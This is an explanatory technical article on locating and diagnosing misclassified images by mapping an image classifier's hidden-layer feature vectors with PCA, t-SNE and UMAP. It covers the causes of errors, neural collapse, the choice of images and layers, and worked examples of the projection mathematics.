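# Finding and explaining misclassified images with projections of a classifier's hidden-layer features

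## What the map shows and why errors can be found on it

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture a class, such as "cat" or "garbage truck", from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which work out the class through many steps of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, using labelled pictures. For each picture, the network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, and pictures with similar numbers tend to look alike or show the same thing. A projection reduces these to two numbers per picture. An analyst can then plot a whole dataset as a scatter of points, called a map, and look for places where the classifier's predictions disagree with the recorded labels. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, particularly its 50,000 validation images. For most classifiers these are held-out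 images, meaning labelled images that were not used in training.

### From pixels to a class

Each layer of a neural network computes new numbers from those in the layer before it. *Exploring the Deep Feature Space of a Cell Classification Neural Network* (Webb, Lei and colleagues, 2018) describes a small network that sorts fluorescence images of white blood cells into lymphocytes and neutrophils. Each image is a grid of 78 by 78 pixels with two colour channels. Convolutional layers slide small blocks of weights across the grid. As the data pass through these layers, the grid shrinks in height and width but gains channels, up to 256, and the later channels respond to more complex patterns than the early ones. Densely connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, then work on a plain list of numbers, and the network outputs a probability for each cell type.

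An image's feature vector, which many papers call an embedding, is the list of numbers that a chosen hidden layer produces for that image. The layer is usually the penultimate one, the last before the class scores. Feature vectors can be long. *Topological structure of complex predictions* (Liu, Dey and Gleich, 2022) uses 2,048 numbers per image from ResNet-50, a widely used network for photographs. Together the numbers are enough to classify the object, but individually they do not correspond to its physical features, as Purdue University's plain-language account of that work, *The mind's eye of a neural network system*, points out.

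What remains after the penultimate layer is simple. Write z for the feature vector. The final layer holds a row of weights w and a constant b (the bias) for each class k, and computes the class score

s_k = w_k · z + b_k, or for all classes at once, s = Wz + b.

The class with the largest score is the prediction. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum:

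p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

The resulting probabilities are positive, add up to 1 and keep the order of the scores. During training, a loss function penalises the network when it gives the recorded class a low probability. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) uses the same set-up.

In an invented example, a classifier has two features and two classes. Its weights are (2, 0) for cat and (0, 2) for dog, and both biases are zero. A photograph of a cat has the feature vector z = (1.0, 1.2). Its cat score is 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 and its dog score is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4, so the classifier predicts dog, with probability exp(2.4) / (exp(2.0) + exp(2.4)), or about 0.60. The two scores are equal when the two features are equal, so the boundary between the classes is the line z₁ = z₂. The photograph is on the dog side, only 0.14 from the boundary. With more features, the boundary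 is a hyperplane, a flat surface of higher dimension, as *Joint Domain-Class Modeling for Federated Learning Under Feature Skew* (2026) explains for any final layer with one output per class.

A misclassified image is therefore one whose feature vector lies on the wrong side of a boundary according to its recorded label. Suppose another image labeled "cat" has the feature vector (0.2, 2.0). Its scores are 0.4 and 4.0, which give a dog probability of about 0.97, so it lies far on the dog side of the boundary. The network may have computed poor features for a real cat, or the picture may show a dog that somebody mislabeled, but the calculation is the same in both cases.

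Errors can be found on a map because images with nearby feature vectors get similar scores. If two vectors are a distance d apart, their scores for class k differ by at most d times the length of w_k, which is 2d in the invented example. So the network will usually also classify an image labelled "cat" as "dog" if it lies among hundreds labelled "dog", and its colour makes it stand out. Errors with the same cause may also lie close together. If the network computes similar features for all cats in kennels and those features fall on the dog side, the misclassified cats form a group.

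However, images with nearby scores can have distant features. With 2,048 features and only ten classes, z can move in many directions without changing the scores, so feature vectors contain distinctions that the class probabilities lack. Liu and colleagues found subgroups with visibly different content among the images for which ResNet-50 predicted "gas pump".

The feature vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so they have to be projected onto a plane before anyone can look at them. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep each image close to its nearest neighbours. Some distortion is unavoidable because a plane cannot preserve all the original distances. For example, four points in a plane cannot all be equally far from one another. Webb and colleagues mapped 900 cells, showing each as a small picture instead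 of a dot. A dashed line marks their estimate of the boundary between predicted neutrophils on the left and predicted lymphocytes on the right, and coloured circles mark the misclassified cells. The classifier was right on 95% of 5,625 test images, which leaves roughly 280 errors, a lot to review one at a time in no particular order.

### Why a label and a prediction disagree

A disagreement between label and prediction can have four causes, and they call for different repairs.

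A misclassified image may have the wrong label. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators relabelled ImageNet's validation images from scratch with suggestions from models, and the team judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) combined the new labels with the predictions of public classifiers. The original label was wrong for 11.1% of all images, 28% of the images that one ResNet-50 misclassifies, and 61% of the images that all 66 classifiers in the main group misclassify. Under an earlier relabelling, the first and last of these shares are 15.7% and 69%, and the two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of images. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but under both relabellings wrong labels are much more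 common among the images that all 66 classifiers misclassify than among all images.

An ambiguous image has more than one defensible answer. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph that shows an ox, a barn and a fence but has the single label "ox". A prediction of "barn" counts as an error even though the photograph shows one. By the count of Volkov and colleagues, a third of the validation images show objects from several classes, and the recorded label typically reflects the search query that retrieved the picture. Class definitions can also overlap. ImageNet has classes for both "African elephant" and "tusker", and an African elephant is also a tusker.

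Some images are unlike the training data. The object may belong to no class on the list or be an unusual member of its class. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of both. In that study, a panel of five experts reviewed every apparent mistake that one large classifier made on 20,000 ImageNet images. The classifier predicted "hamster" for a picture labelled "syringe" that showed a chinchilla, an animal with no ImageNet class. It also predicted "hamper" for an unusual stove.

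The remaining cause is systematic error, where a classifier is markedly less accurate on a slice (a set of images that share a describable property) than on comparable images. Volkov and colleagues marked toys, drawings and other stylised depictions in their new labels. The classifier EfficientNetV2 was right on 88.8% of the images with one labelled class, but on only 79.0% of the 410 among them that carry this mark. The sampling error for 410 images is about two percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. A network may also rely on an object's surroundings. The expert panel saw a photograph of a desk with a monitor and a mouse for which the classifier predicted "desktop computer", though no computer was in the picture. This error is systematic only if the classifier is markedly less accurate on desks without computers as a group, which one photograph cannot establish.

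The causes overlap. Stylised depictions are also rare in training data, and Volkov and colleagues attribute the drop to that rarity. Many mistakes fit none of the four causes neatly. Of the 378 mistakes that the panel upheld, 64% confused two similar classes, such as the dog breeds kuvasz and Great Pyrenees. Such an error may be a near miss at the boundary, like the invented cat at (1.0, 1.2), or one instance of a weakness on the whole breed, and one image is not enough to tell which.

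Accuracy, the share of images on which prediction and label agree, cannot separate these causes because every disagreement lowers it by the same amount. A confusion matrix is a more detailed table that counts the images for each combination of recorded label (row) and predicted class (column). Suppose the cell for label "cat" and prediction "dog" contains ten images. They could be ten dogs with the wrong label, ten pictures of a cat and a dog together, ten hairless cats of a breed absent from the training set, or ten ordinary cats in kennels. The count is ten in each case because the table includes only each image's label and predicted class, not the image itself.

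Some mislabelled images are counted as correct because the classifier predicts the wrong label they were given. Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, contains seven pictures of cars labelled "cassette player", possibly because the photographs came from sales listings that mentioned the stereo (Liu and colleagues offer this as a conjecture; the Purdue account gives it as fact). When Liu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50 a hundred times, the prediction differed from the label for an average of only 1.3 of the seven cars. The other five or six were on the diagonal of the confusion matrix, with the correct answers. The team also used the feature vectors to link each image to its five nearest neighbours, then condensed the links into a network of small groups, an alternative to the scatter plot. In 74 of the hundred runs, all seven cars were close together in this network,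 with images of another class beside them, and in every run at least four were. None of 10,000 random groups of seven met the same criteria. The researchers already knew which seven images to look for, so the test measures how stable the pattern is, not how likely a newcomer would be to notice it.

Even correcting the labels may barely change accuracy. On images that contain at least one valid class, Volkov and colleagues report that the classifier EVA-02 scores 91.33% with the old labels and 91.38% with the new ones. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the new scoring accepts any of an image's several labels, but anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that little had changed.

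To sort errors by cause, people have had to look at the images again. The expert panel reviewed 676 apparent mistakes and found that in 298 of them the prediction was correct or unclear, or the original label was wrong. Peychev and colleagues automated much of this work and applied it to 962 models. Their program needs new annotations of every class in an image, 161 hand-made groups of similar classes and, for objects outside the list of classes, the ten training images that look most like the misclassified one. Finding those ten images is a neighbour search, and a map shows something close to the results of that search for all the images at once.

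### The procedure and its origins

An analyst runs held-out images through the trained classifier and saves each image's feature vector, prediction and recorded label. A projection turns the vectors into a map. The analyst colours the points by label, marks the misclassified images and looks at the pictures in any error cluster, a group of misclassified images that lie close together. Because the projection can create or break up such groups, the analyst then checks whether the images are also close together in the original feature vectors. If they are, the analyst looks for an explanation, which may be a batch of label errors or a shared property such as "cats in kennels". An explanation based on a shared property should also apply to new images, so the analyst gathers some with and without the property and compares the classifier's accuracy on the two sets.

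The practice grew out of general data visualisation. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) used the terms "map" and "map points", and one of their tests used 6,000 handwritten digits. They worked from pixel values, without a classifier, and used the class labels only to colour the points. Most of the digits that landed in the wrong group were distorted, and many were hard to identify by eye, an early sign that a misplaced point can lead to a problematic picture.

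Researchers began using neural-network features a few years later. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky and colleagues, whose network won the 2012 ImageNet competition, showed test images beside the training images with the nearest feature vectors in the last hidden layer. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a network of the same design and made t-SNE maps of the ImageNet validation images from two of its layers. They coloured the points by broad categories, such as indoor and outdoor scenes. The categories were mixed in the map from the first pooling layer, near the input, but formed clear clusters in the map from the second-to-last hidden layer, even though the training labels did not include them. Donahue and colleagues wanted to show that the features carried over to other tasks, and they did not mark errors on the maps.

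*UMAP* (2018) introduced the other projection now in common use and presented it as suitable for both visualization and preparing data for further analysis. Webb and colleagues tried it on their blood cell data within the year and found it much faster than t-SNE. On their t-SNE maps, they gave misclassified cells a darker shade and scaled each point by the certainty of its prediction, so that readers could distinguish confident errors from uncertain ones.

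## Choosing the images and the layer

Before computing a map, an analyst chooses which images to plot and which model and layer to take the feature vectors from. A poor choice of images can make label errors look like correct predictions. If the layer is poorly chosen, its features can lack the differences that would explain an error, and a projection cannot recover them.

### Training images or held-out images

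A large network can fit almost any labels. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which researchers replaced some or all of the labels with random ones. With unchanged training settings, the networks learned to reproduce the labels perfectly in both cases. As the share of random labels approached 100%, the error rate on new images approached 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

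Suppose a training picture of a dog is labelled "cat". Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts "cat" for it, so its feature vector ends up on the cat side of the boundary. The prediction matches the label and the point has the same colour as the real cats around it, so nothing on the map shows that the label is wrong.

Most of the label errors in a training set could be missed this way. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained ImageNet classifiers on 600 images per class and continued after training accuracy had passed 99.6%. At that level, a network misclassifies 2,400 of the 600,000 training images. Even if only 1.2% of the training labels were wrong, a tenth of the share that Volkov and colleagues found among the validation labels, there would be 7,200 wrong labels, and the network's predictions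 would match at least 4,800 of them and be counted as correct.

Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, measured how far such images move. They took pairs of classes from four image datasets, gave random labels to between 2.5% and 40% of the training images, and trained networks until the results stopped changing. For each relabelled image, they calculated the distance between its feature vector and the average vector of unseen test images from its true class. They took a larger sum of these distances to mean that the network had memorised more. As memorisation grew, the test images of each class also spread out, roughly in proportion at first. Wrong training labels therefore blur the classes on a map of held-out images too, but they do not pull each mislabelled held-out image towards the class its label names.

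The main reason to use held-out images is that wrong labels are easier to spot. If a held-out image of a dog is labelled "cat", a good classifier will usually predict "dog", and the image's point will stand out in the projection. This works less well when the same mistake is common in the training set. If the set contains many cars labelled "cassette player", like the seven in Imagenette, the classifier learns the mistake and repeats it on new cars.

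Held-out images are also scarcer, and an analyst may need two sets of them. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) used validation images to fit their slice discovery method, an algorithm that groups images into candidate slices with high error, and then applied the groups to separate test images. A group whose high error rate in one set is due to chance is unlikely to have a high error rate in the other. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) kept only one chest X-ray per patient before splitting their data. They did this to limit the effect of noisy labels, but it also keeps near-duplicates of held-out X-rays out of the training set.

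### When the training labels are the target

To clean the training set itself, the analyst can use cross-validation. The analyst divides the training images into, say, five parts, trains five networks, each on four of the parts, and uses each network to classify the images in the part it left out. Every image then has a prediction from a network that never trained on its label.

However, the five sets of feature vectors should not be plotted on one map, because the order and meaning of the numbers in a hidden layer depend on the training run. The 100th number from one network has no particular relation to the 100th from another. The analyst can draw five maps, or take the predictions from the five networks and all the feature vectors from a single model that never used the labels. Single predictions also need some caution. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks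 which had memorised the same random labels agreed on the training images but differed substantially on new ones. Random labels are an extreme case, but repeating the cross-validation with different random starts would show which disagreements persist.

An easier remedy is to use an early checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained several kinds of network on partly randomised labels and tested them at regular intervals on correctly labelled images. Test accuracy peaked early, then fell as the networks fitted the wrong labels. Networks tend to learn patterns shared by many images first and exceptions, such as wrong labels, later. *ChronoSelect* (2025) describes the rule, used by many training methods for noisy labels, that an image whose training loss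 stays small is probably labelled correctly.

The checkpoint that classifies new images best may come too late in training for finding label errors. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) includes an experiment on pictures of cats and dogs, some with random labels. At the two larger network sizes, the deeper networks reached their lowest average test error only after they had memorised all the random labels. An analyst looking for wrong labels needs a checkpoint from before the network memorises them, even if a later one has better test accuracy. However, an early checkpoint also misclassifies unusual images with correct labels, because the network has not learned them yet.

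### What training removes from the penultimate layer

Training also changes the feature vectors of correctly labelled images. Papyan and colleagues studied what happens when training continues after the network classifies practically every training image correctly, which was already common practice. They named the result neural collapse. Let μ_c be the average feature vector of the training images in class c, and μ_G the average over all classes. As training goes on, four things happen together:

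- The images of each class converge on their class mean, so z − μ_c shrinks towards zero for every training image.
- The class means, measured from μ_G, approach equal lengths and equal angles. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1), the widest spacing possible.
- The final layer's weights w_c line up with μ_c − μ_G, apart from a common scale.
- The prediction becomes the class whose mean is nearest to z in ordinary straight-line distance.

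With three classes, the means end up at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each class gathers at its own corner. Papyan and colleagues measured this trend in 21 networks, one for each combination of three designs and seven datasets, including ImageNet. They trained 480 networks at different learning rates and picked the one with the best test accuracy for each combination.

For diagnosing errors, the main problem is the loss of variation within classes. If all cats had the same feature vector, no projection could separate cats in kennels from cats on sofas. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a network is trained only to tell animals from objects, using images of five kinds of animal and five kinds of object. Under complete collapse, every image would have one of just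 two feature vectors. Anyone trying to recover the ten kinds from those vectors could do no better than guess among five, an accuracy of 20%.

Equal spacing also removes information about how similar the classes are. The dog breeds kuvasz and Great Pyrenees would be as far apart as a kuvasz and a garbage truck. An analyst can check for equal spacing without any images by calculating the cosines between the rows of the final layer's weights. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) tracks the spread of these cosines as a practical stand-in for the geometry of the class means.

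Features in the penultimate layer vary less within each class than those in earlier layers, but *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that they usually do not collapse completely. Held-out images collapse much less than training images. Hui and colleagues measured this by dividing the average squared distance of images from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. A ratio of 0.01 would mean that images typically lie ten times closer to their class mean than the class means lie to the overall mean. Across three network designs and five datasets, the ratio fell close to zero on many of the training sets but stayed well above zero on every test set. This is a second reason to map held-out images, because their feature vectors keep more of the variation within each class.

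Even the small variation left among the features of training images can be informative. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels. The feature vectors formed five tight clusters, but a separate t-SNE map of each cluster showed two groups that matched the original classes. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to divide each map in two and trained a linear classifier with the halves as labels. It identified the original ten classes with more than 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The researchers knew in advance that each cluster contained two classes, but an analyst looking for an unknown weakness would not know how many groups to expect.

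The result also depended on how different the merged classes were. Yang and colleagues trained another network on CIFAR-100, using the dataset's official broad categories, which each contain five similar classes. On the map for one vehicle category, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed, but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters were also mixed. When the team combined classes at random instead, the classes separated much better. The finer structure appeared in two network designs, ResNet and DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG.

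Hui and colleagues merged similar classes into two broad categories, trained networks on them, and saved checkpoints during training. They then retrained each checkpoint on the finer classes. The more the training images' features had collapsed, the worse the retrained networks did. Together, the experiments suggest that a penultimate layer keeps large differences within a class and loses subtle ones. Cats in kennels and cats on sofas are much more alike than airplanes and dogs, so the layer may lose the groups that would explain an error.

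### Earlier layers

An earlier layer may retain variation within a class that the penultimate layer has lost. *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022) defines the class mean and the variation around it for any layer, so an analyst can calculate the same ratio at each layer and see where the variation disappears. In a small experiment by Hui and colleagues, with three hidden layers and 1,000 handwritten digits, the last hidden layer collapsed first and most strongly, and the first hidden layer collapsed least. They call this evidence preliminary.

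Better evidence comes from networks that have memorised wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the hidden layers still contained the true class. At each layer, they used PCA to fit a subspace to the feature vectors of the training images labelled as each class, including the mislabelled ones. They then assigned an image to the class whose subspace made the smallest angle with its feature vector. In one test, a digit classifier had fitted a training set in which 36% of the labels were wrong. Applied to a middle layer, the method still gave the true class for over 90% of the training images, so it must have found the true class for at least 26 of every 36 mislabelled images.

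When applied to later layers, the same method often reproduced the wrong labels almost perfectly. So a mislabelled training image can sit among images of its true class in a middle layer and among images of its recorded class near the output. However, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the lowest level of label noise, no layer did better on test images than the network's own predictions. The networks were also trained without several common safeguards against memorisation, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary use.

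Webb and colleagues visually compared UMAP maps of every layer of their blood cell classifier. For each map, they flattened the layer's grid of numbers into one list per cell, and they used the same random seed throughout to make the maps easier to compare. One group of neutrophils was already fairly separate at the first convolutional layer, probably cells that a person could also recognise by eye. The two cell types were well separated from the seventh layer on. To study individual errors, they marked the misclassified cells on maps of the first densely connected layer.

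Early layers have three drawbacks. First, their feature vectors can be very long. In the ResNet-18 that Ketha and Ramaswamy used, the vectors have 16,384 numbers in the early layers and 512 in the penultimate layer. Second, each number in a flattened grid belongs to a position in the picture, so a cat on the left and the same cat on the right may get quite different vectors. Averaging each channel over the grid reduces this problem but discards the positions. Third, and more fundamentally, only the penultimate layer is directly linked to the class scores. Two images that are close together in an early layer may still get different predictions because many more calculations follow. An earlier layer is therefore better for investigating an error cluster than for a first look at the errors.

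### The classifier's own features or an outside model's

Feature vectors can also come from a different model. Of the eight earlier slice discovery methods that Olesen and colleagues list, five can use the classifier's own features. Two use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions so that a picture and a matching description get similar vectors. Another option is a self-supervised model, which learns from images alone, for example by giving similar vectors to two crops of the same photograph. Newer models of both kinds appeared in 2025, including Google's SigLIP 2, which learns from captions, and Meta's self-supervised DINOv3.

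The argument for using the classifier's own features is that its final layer receives no other input. If two groups of images are far apart in the penultimate layer, the network has computed something different for them, even if nobody has named the difference. Olesen and colleagues chose these features for that reason when they examined a classifier for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Among X-rays without the condition, they looked at samples from the groups where the classifier did worst and best. ECG cables were visible in 95% of the sample from the worst group and 10% of the sample from the best. They noticed the cables without any label in the dataset pointing to them.

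An outside model such as CLIP is useful when the classifier has discarded a distinction that matters. If the classifier computes nearly the same features for cats in kennels and cats on sofas, a map of those features will scatter any misclassified kennel cats among the others. CLIP's features probably separate the two settings, since captions often mention them, so the errors may form a cluster on a CLIP map. Eyuboglu and colleagues used such features partly because people find the resulting groups easier to understand and a program can describe them in words. Their method found 36% of the slices in a large test, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, although the features were not the only difference between the methods.

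However, a cluster on an outside map does not establish that the setting caused the errors. The outside model can also miss details that matter. Captions seldom mention the marks left by a particular scanner, so CLIP's features may barely reflect a mark that the classifier relies on. For specialised images, a general model may miss the relevant details altogether, and Eyuboglu and colleagues point to models built for medical and satellite images instead.

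Using both maps gives more information than either alone. An error cluster that appears only in the classifier's own features suggests that the classifier responds to a cue the outside features don't capture, such as a scanner mark. If a cluster appears only in the outside features, the classifier may not separate that kind of image from the rest of its class.

Features from an outside model also help find mistakes in training labels. If the model never trained on the labels in question, a dog labelled "cat" will normally lie among the dogs. An outside classifier trained on ImageNet's labels lacks this advantage for ImageNet's training images, because it may have memorised the same mistakes.

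### Distance, normalisation and the classes on one map

Most projections start by finding each image's nearest neighbours, and the result depends on what "near" means. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Cosine similarity compares only their directions:

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|).

The invented cat image from the two-feature example has z = (1.0, 1.2) and is classified as a dog with probability 0.60. A second image, at (2.0, 2.4), has the same direction but twice the length, and its dog probability is 0.69. A third, at (1.2, 1.0), is on the cat side of the boundary. By Euclidean distance, the third image is nearest to the first, at 0.28, while the second is 1.56 away. By cosine similarity, the second is nearest, with the maximum similarity of 1. Cosine similarity keeps images with the same prediction together in this example, but it ignores length, which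 affects how certain the prediction is.

Dividing every vector by its own length removes the difference between the two measures. For vectors of length 1,

|a − b|² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b),

so both give the same order of neighbours. This is the natural treatment for CLIP, whose training compares vectors by their cosine.

For a classifier's own features, the geometry of neural collapse gives some guidance. The squared distance from an image to a class mean is

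|z − μ_c|² = |z − μ_G|² − 2 (z − μ_G) · (μ_c − μ_G) + |μ_c − μ_G|².

The first term is the same for every class, and under complete collapse so is the last, because the centred class means have equal lengths. The nearest class mean then also has the highest cosine similarity, provided the analyst first subtracts μ_G from every vector. The two measures can still give different neighbours for individual images. Euclidean distance on the unscaled features is a reasonable default for the penultimate layer, because the distance between two images limits how much their scores can differ. If an error cluster disappears when the analyst switches to cosine similarity, differences in vector length may have helped to create it.

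Another common step is to rescale each feature to the same spread across the dataset. This prevents a few features with large values from dominating the distances, but it also gives features that hardly vary as much influence as the rest. Rescaling may be necessary for early layers and combinations of several layers. In the penultimate layer, it changes the distances between images, even though the final layer uses the features at their original scale.

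The last choice is whether to put all classes on one map. A joint map shows which class a misclassified image falls in and which classes overlap. But the gaps between classes usually take up most of the space, which makes groups within a class harder to see. Yang and colleagues found such groups by mapping each merged class separately. A map of all images labelled "cat" includes cats that the classifier missed and other animals wrongly labelled as cats, while a map of all images predicted to be "cat" includes other animals that it mistook for cats. Olesen and colleagues also grouped X-rays with and without the disease separately, so that each group contained only one type of error.

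| Question | Images | Features | Classes on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which held-out labels may be wrong? | Held-out images | Penultimate layer, then an outside model as a check | All together |
| Which training labels may be wrong? | Training images, with predictions from cross-validation or an early checkpoint | Outside model that never used these labels, or a middle layer of the classifier | All together |
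| Which classes does the classifier confuse? | Held-out images | Penultimate layer | All together |
| Does the classifier depend on an unlabelled cue, such as ECG cables? | Held-out images, with some kept back for testing | Penultimate layer | One recorded class at a time |
| On which kinds of image within a class is it weak? | Held-out images, with some kept back for testing | Penultimate layer and an outside model, on separate maps | One recorded class at a time |
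| At what depth do two groups separate or merge? | The same held-out images for every layer | Several layers of the classifier | Only the classes concerned |

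## Computing the two-dimensional map

The feature vector of image i is z_i, and its position on the map is the coordinate pair y_i. PCA computes all the positions with a single formula. t-SNE and UMAP start from a rough layout and improve it in many small steps.

### PCA

PCA subtracts the overall mean μ_G from every feature vector and looks for the direction in which the results vary most. Write u for a direction (a vector of length 1) and N for the number of images. The first direction, u_1, maximises the variance

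(1/N) Σ_i (u · (z_i − μ_G))².

The second, u_2, maximises the same quantity among the directions at right angles to u_1. Software finds both as eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of features varies together. The position of an image is then

y_i = (u_1 · (z_i − μ_G), u_2 · (z_i − μ_G)).

In *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, Draganov and Dohn (2024) write the objective in terms of pairs of images. The PCA positions minimise

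Σ_i Σ_j ((z_i − μ_G) · (z_j − μ_G) − y_i · y_j)²,

so they reproduce the dot products between centred vectors as closely as two dimensions allow. Because the differences are squared, pairs with large dot products dominate the sum. PCA therefore preserves broad contrasts better than it preserves each image's closest neighbours.

PCA has no neighbourhood setting or random start, so a second run gives the same map, except that an axis may be flipped. The one number to check is the share of the total variance that the two directions account for, which can be tiny for a well-trained classifier. Under complete neural collapse with C classes of equal size, the class means vary equally in C − 1 directions, so two directions account for 2/(C − 1) of the variance. That is 22% for ten classes and 0.2% for ImageNet's 1,000. Held-out features collapse only partly, but with many classes a PCA map will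 still tend to put several on top of one another.

Projecting ordinary pixels with PCA can also mix the classes together. In *A Comparative Study of UMAP and Other Dimensionality Reduction Methods*, Zhang, Ding and Jin (2026) projected the pixel values of Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing and accessories in ten classes. They then classified each test picture by its nearest neighbours on the map. The error was 52% on the PCA map, compared with 15% using neighbours in the original pixels.

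PCA is more useful as a first step before t-SNE or UMAP. Van der Maaten and Hinton used PCA to reduce every dataset to 30 dimensions before computing a map. This made distances faster to compute and removed some noise without severely changing the distances. The number of dimensions to keep depends on the number of classes. Their image datasets had 10 to 40 classes, but with 1,000 fully collapsed classes, 30 dimensions would account for only 3% of the variance between class means.

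### t-SNE

t-SNE begins by turning distances into affinities. For image i, the affinity to image j is

p_{j|i} = exp(−|z_i − z_j|² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{m≠i} exp(−|z_i − z_m|² / 2σ_i²),

where σ_i controls how quickly affinity falls with distance. The affinities of one image to all the others add up to 1.

Suppose there are only three other images, at squared distances 1, 2 and 4, and σ_i² = 0.5. Then 2σ_i² = 1, and the three exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018. Dividing each by their sum, 0.522, gives affinities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The third image is twice as far away as the first, but its affinity is about a twentieth as large. Squared distances of 101, 102 and 104 would give the same affinities, because the affinities depend only on the differences between squared distances. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) traces several distortions to this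 property.

The analyst does not choose σ_i directly. The setting is the perplexity, and t-SNE searches for the σ_i that gives each image this value:

perplexity = 2^{H_i}, with H_i = −Σ_j p_{j|i} log₂ p_{j|i}.

Perplexity is a smooth count of neighbours. In the example it is 2.0, because the third image has a very small affinity. Raising σ_i² to 2 changes the affinities to 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21, and the perplexity rises to 2.9. Every image gets the same perplexity, so σ_i is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones. An isolated image therefore has as many effective neighbours as one in the middle of its class.

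t-SNE then averages the two directions, p_ij = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}) / 2N, which makes all the affinities in the dataset add up to 1. The map has affinities of its own:

q_ij = (1 + |y_i − y_j|²)⁻¹ / Σ_{m≠l} (1 + |y_m − y_l|²)⁻¹.

The objective is to make the two sets of affinities match, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

L = Σ_{i≠j} p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

L increases a lot when two images have close features (large p_ij) but distant points on the map (small q_ij). It increases much less when dissimilar images have points that are close together.

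The two formulas use different curves, which produces the gaps between groups on a typical t-SNE map. Affinity between images in the feature space follows a bell curve, which drops to almost nothing at moderate distances. Affinity on the map follows a heavy-tailed curve, which drops slowly. Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced the heavy-tailed curve to deal with what they call the crowding problem. A plane has too little room for all the images at a moderate distance, because doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only 4, while doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024. In the older method, which also used a bell curve on the map, many weak attractions from these images pulled the groups together in the centre.

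The same three images illustrate the effect. Fix the nearest one at a map distance of 1 and ask where the other two must go for the ratios between the affinities to stay the same:

| Squared distance among the features | Affinity | Map distance with a bell curve | Map distance with the heavy-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

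With the heavy-tailed curve, the third image is more than six times as far away as the first, instead of twice as far. On a real map, each image's position is a compromise between thousands of such distances, so no single pair will match exactly.

t-SNE reaches this compromise by gradient descent. At each step it moves every point a little against the gradient

∂L/∂y_i = 4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_i − y_j) / (1 + |y_i − y_j|²).

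The step pulls the two points together if p_ij is larger than q_ij and pushes them apart if it is smaller. Suppose the three images start at the bell-curve distances of 1, 1.4 and 2. Counting only these pairs, their map affinities are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.19, while the targets are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The first step pulls the nearest image closer and pushes the other two away, with a stronger push on the third than on the second.

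Perplexity is the most important setting. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values and used 40 in their experiments. A low perplexity ties each image to only a few others and can split a class into fragments. Small groups can merge with their surroundings when perplexity is high. At 40, for example, each of Imagenette's seven cars labelled "cassette player" would be tied to many images besides the other six, so the group might not stay separate.

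The right perplexity also depends on the number of images. Ding, Condon and Shah (2018), in *Interpretable dimensionality reduction of single cell transcriptome data with deep generative models*, generated artificial data with six clusters and some scattered outliers. At a perplexity of 30, t-SNE separated the clusters when there were 2,200 points, but with 22,000 points it was hard to tell how many clusters there were. A higher perplexity improved the map.

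The layout also depends on the points' starting positions. The original algorithm starts the points at random positions very close together, and L has many local minima, so different random seeds lead to different layouts. When Ding and colleagues ran t-SNE ten times on their artificial data, the clusters' relative positions changed from run to run. Starting from the PCA coordinates, scaled down so that the points are very close together, makes the broad layout less dependent on chance.

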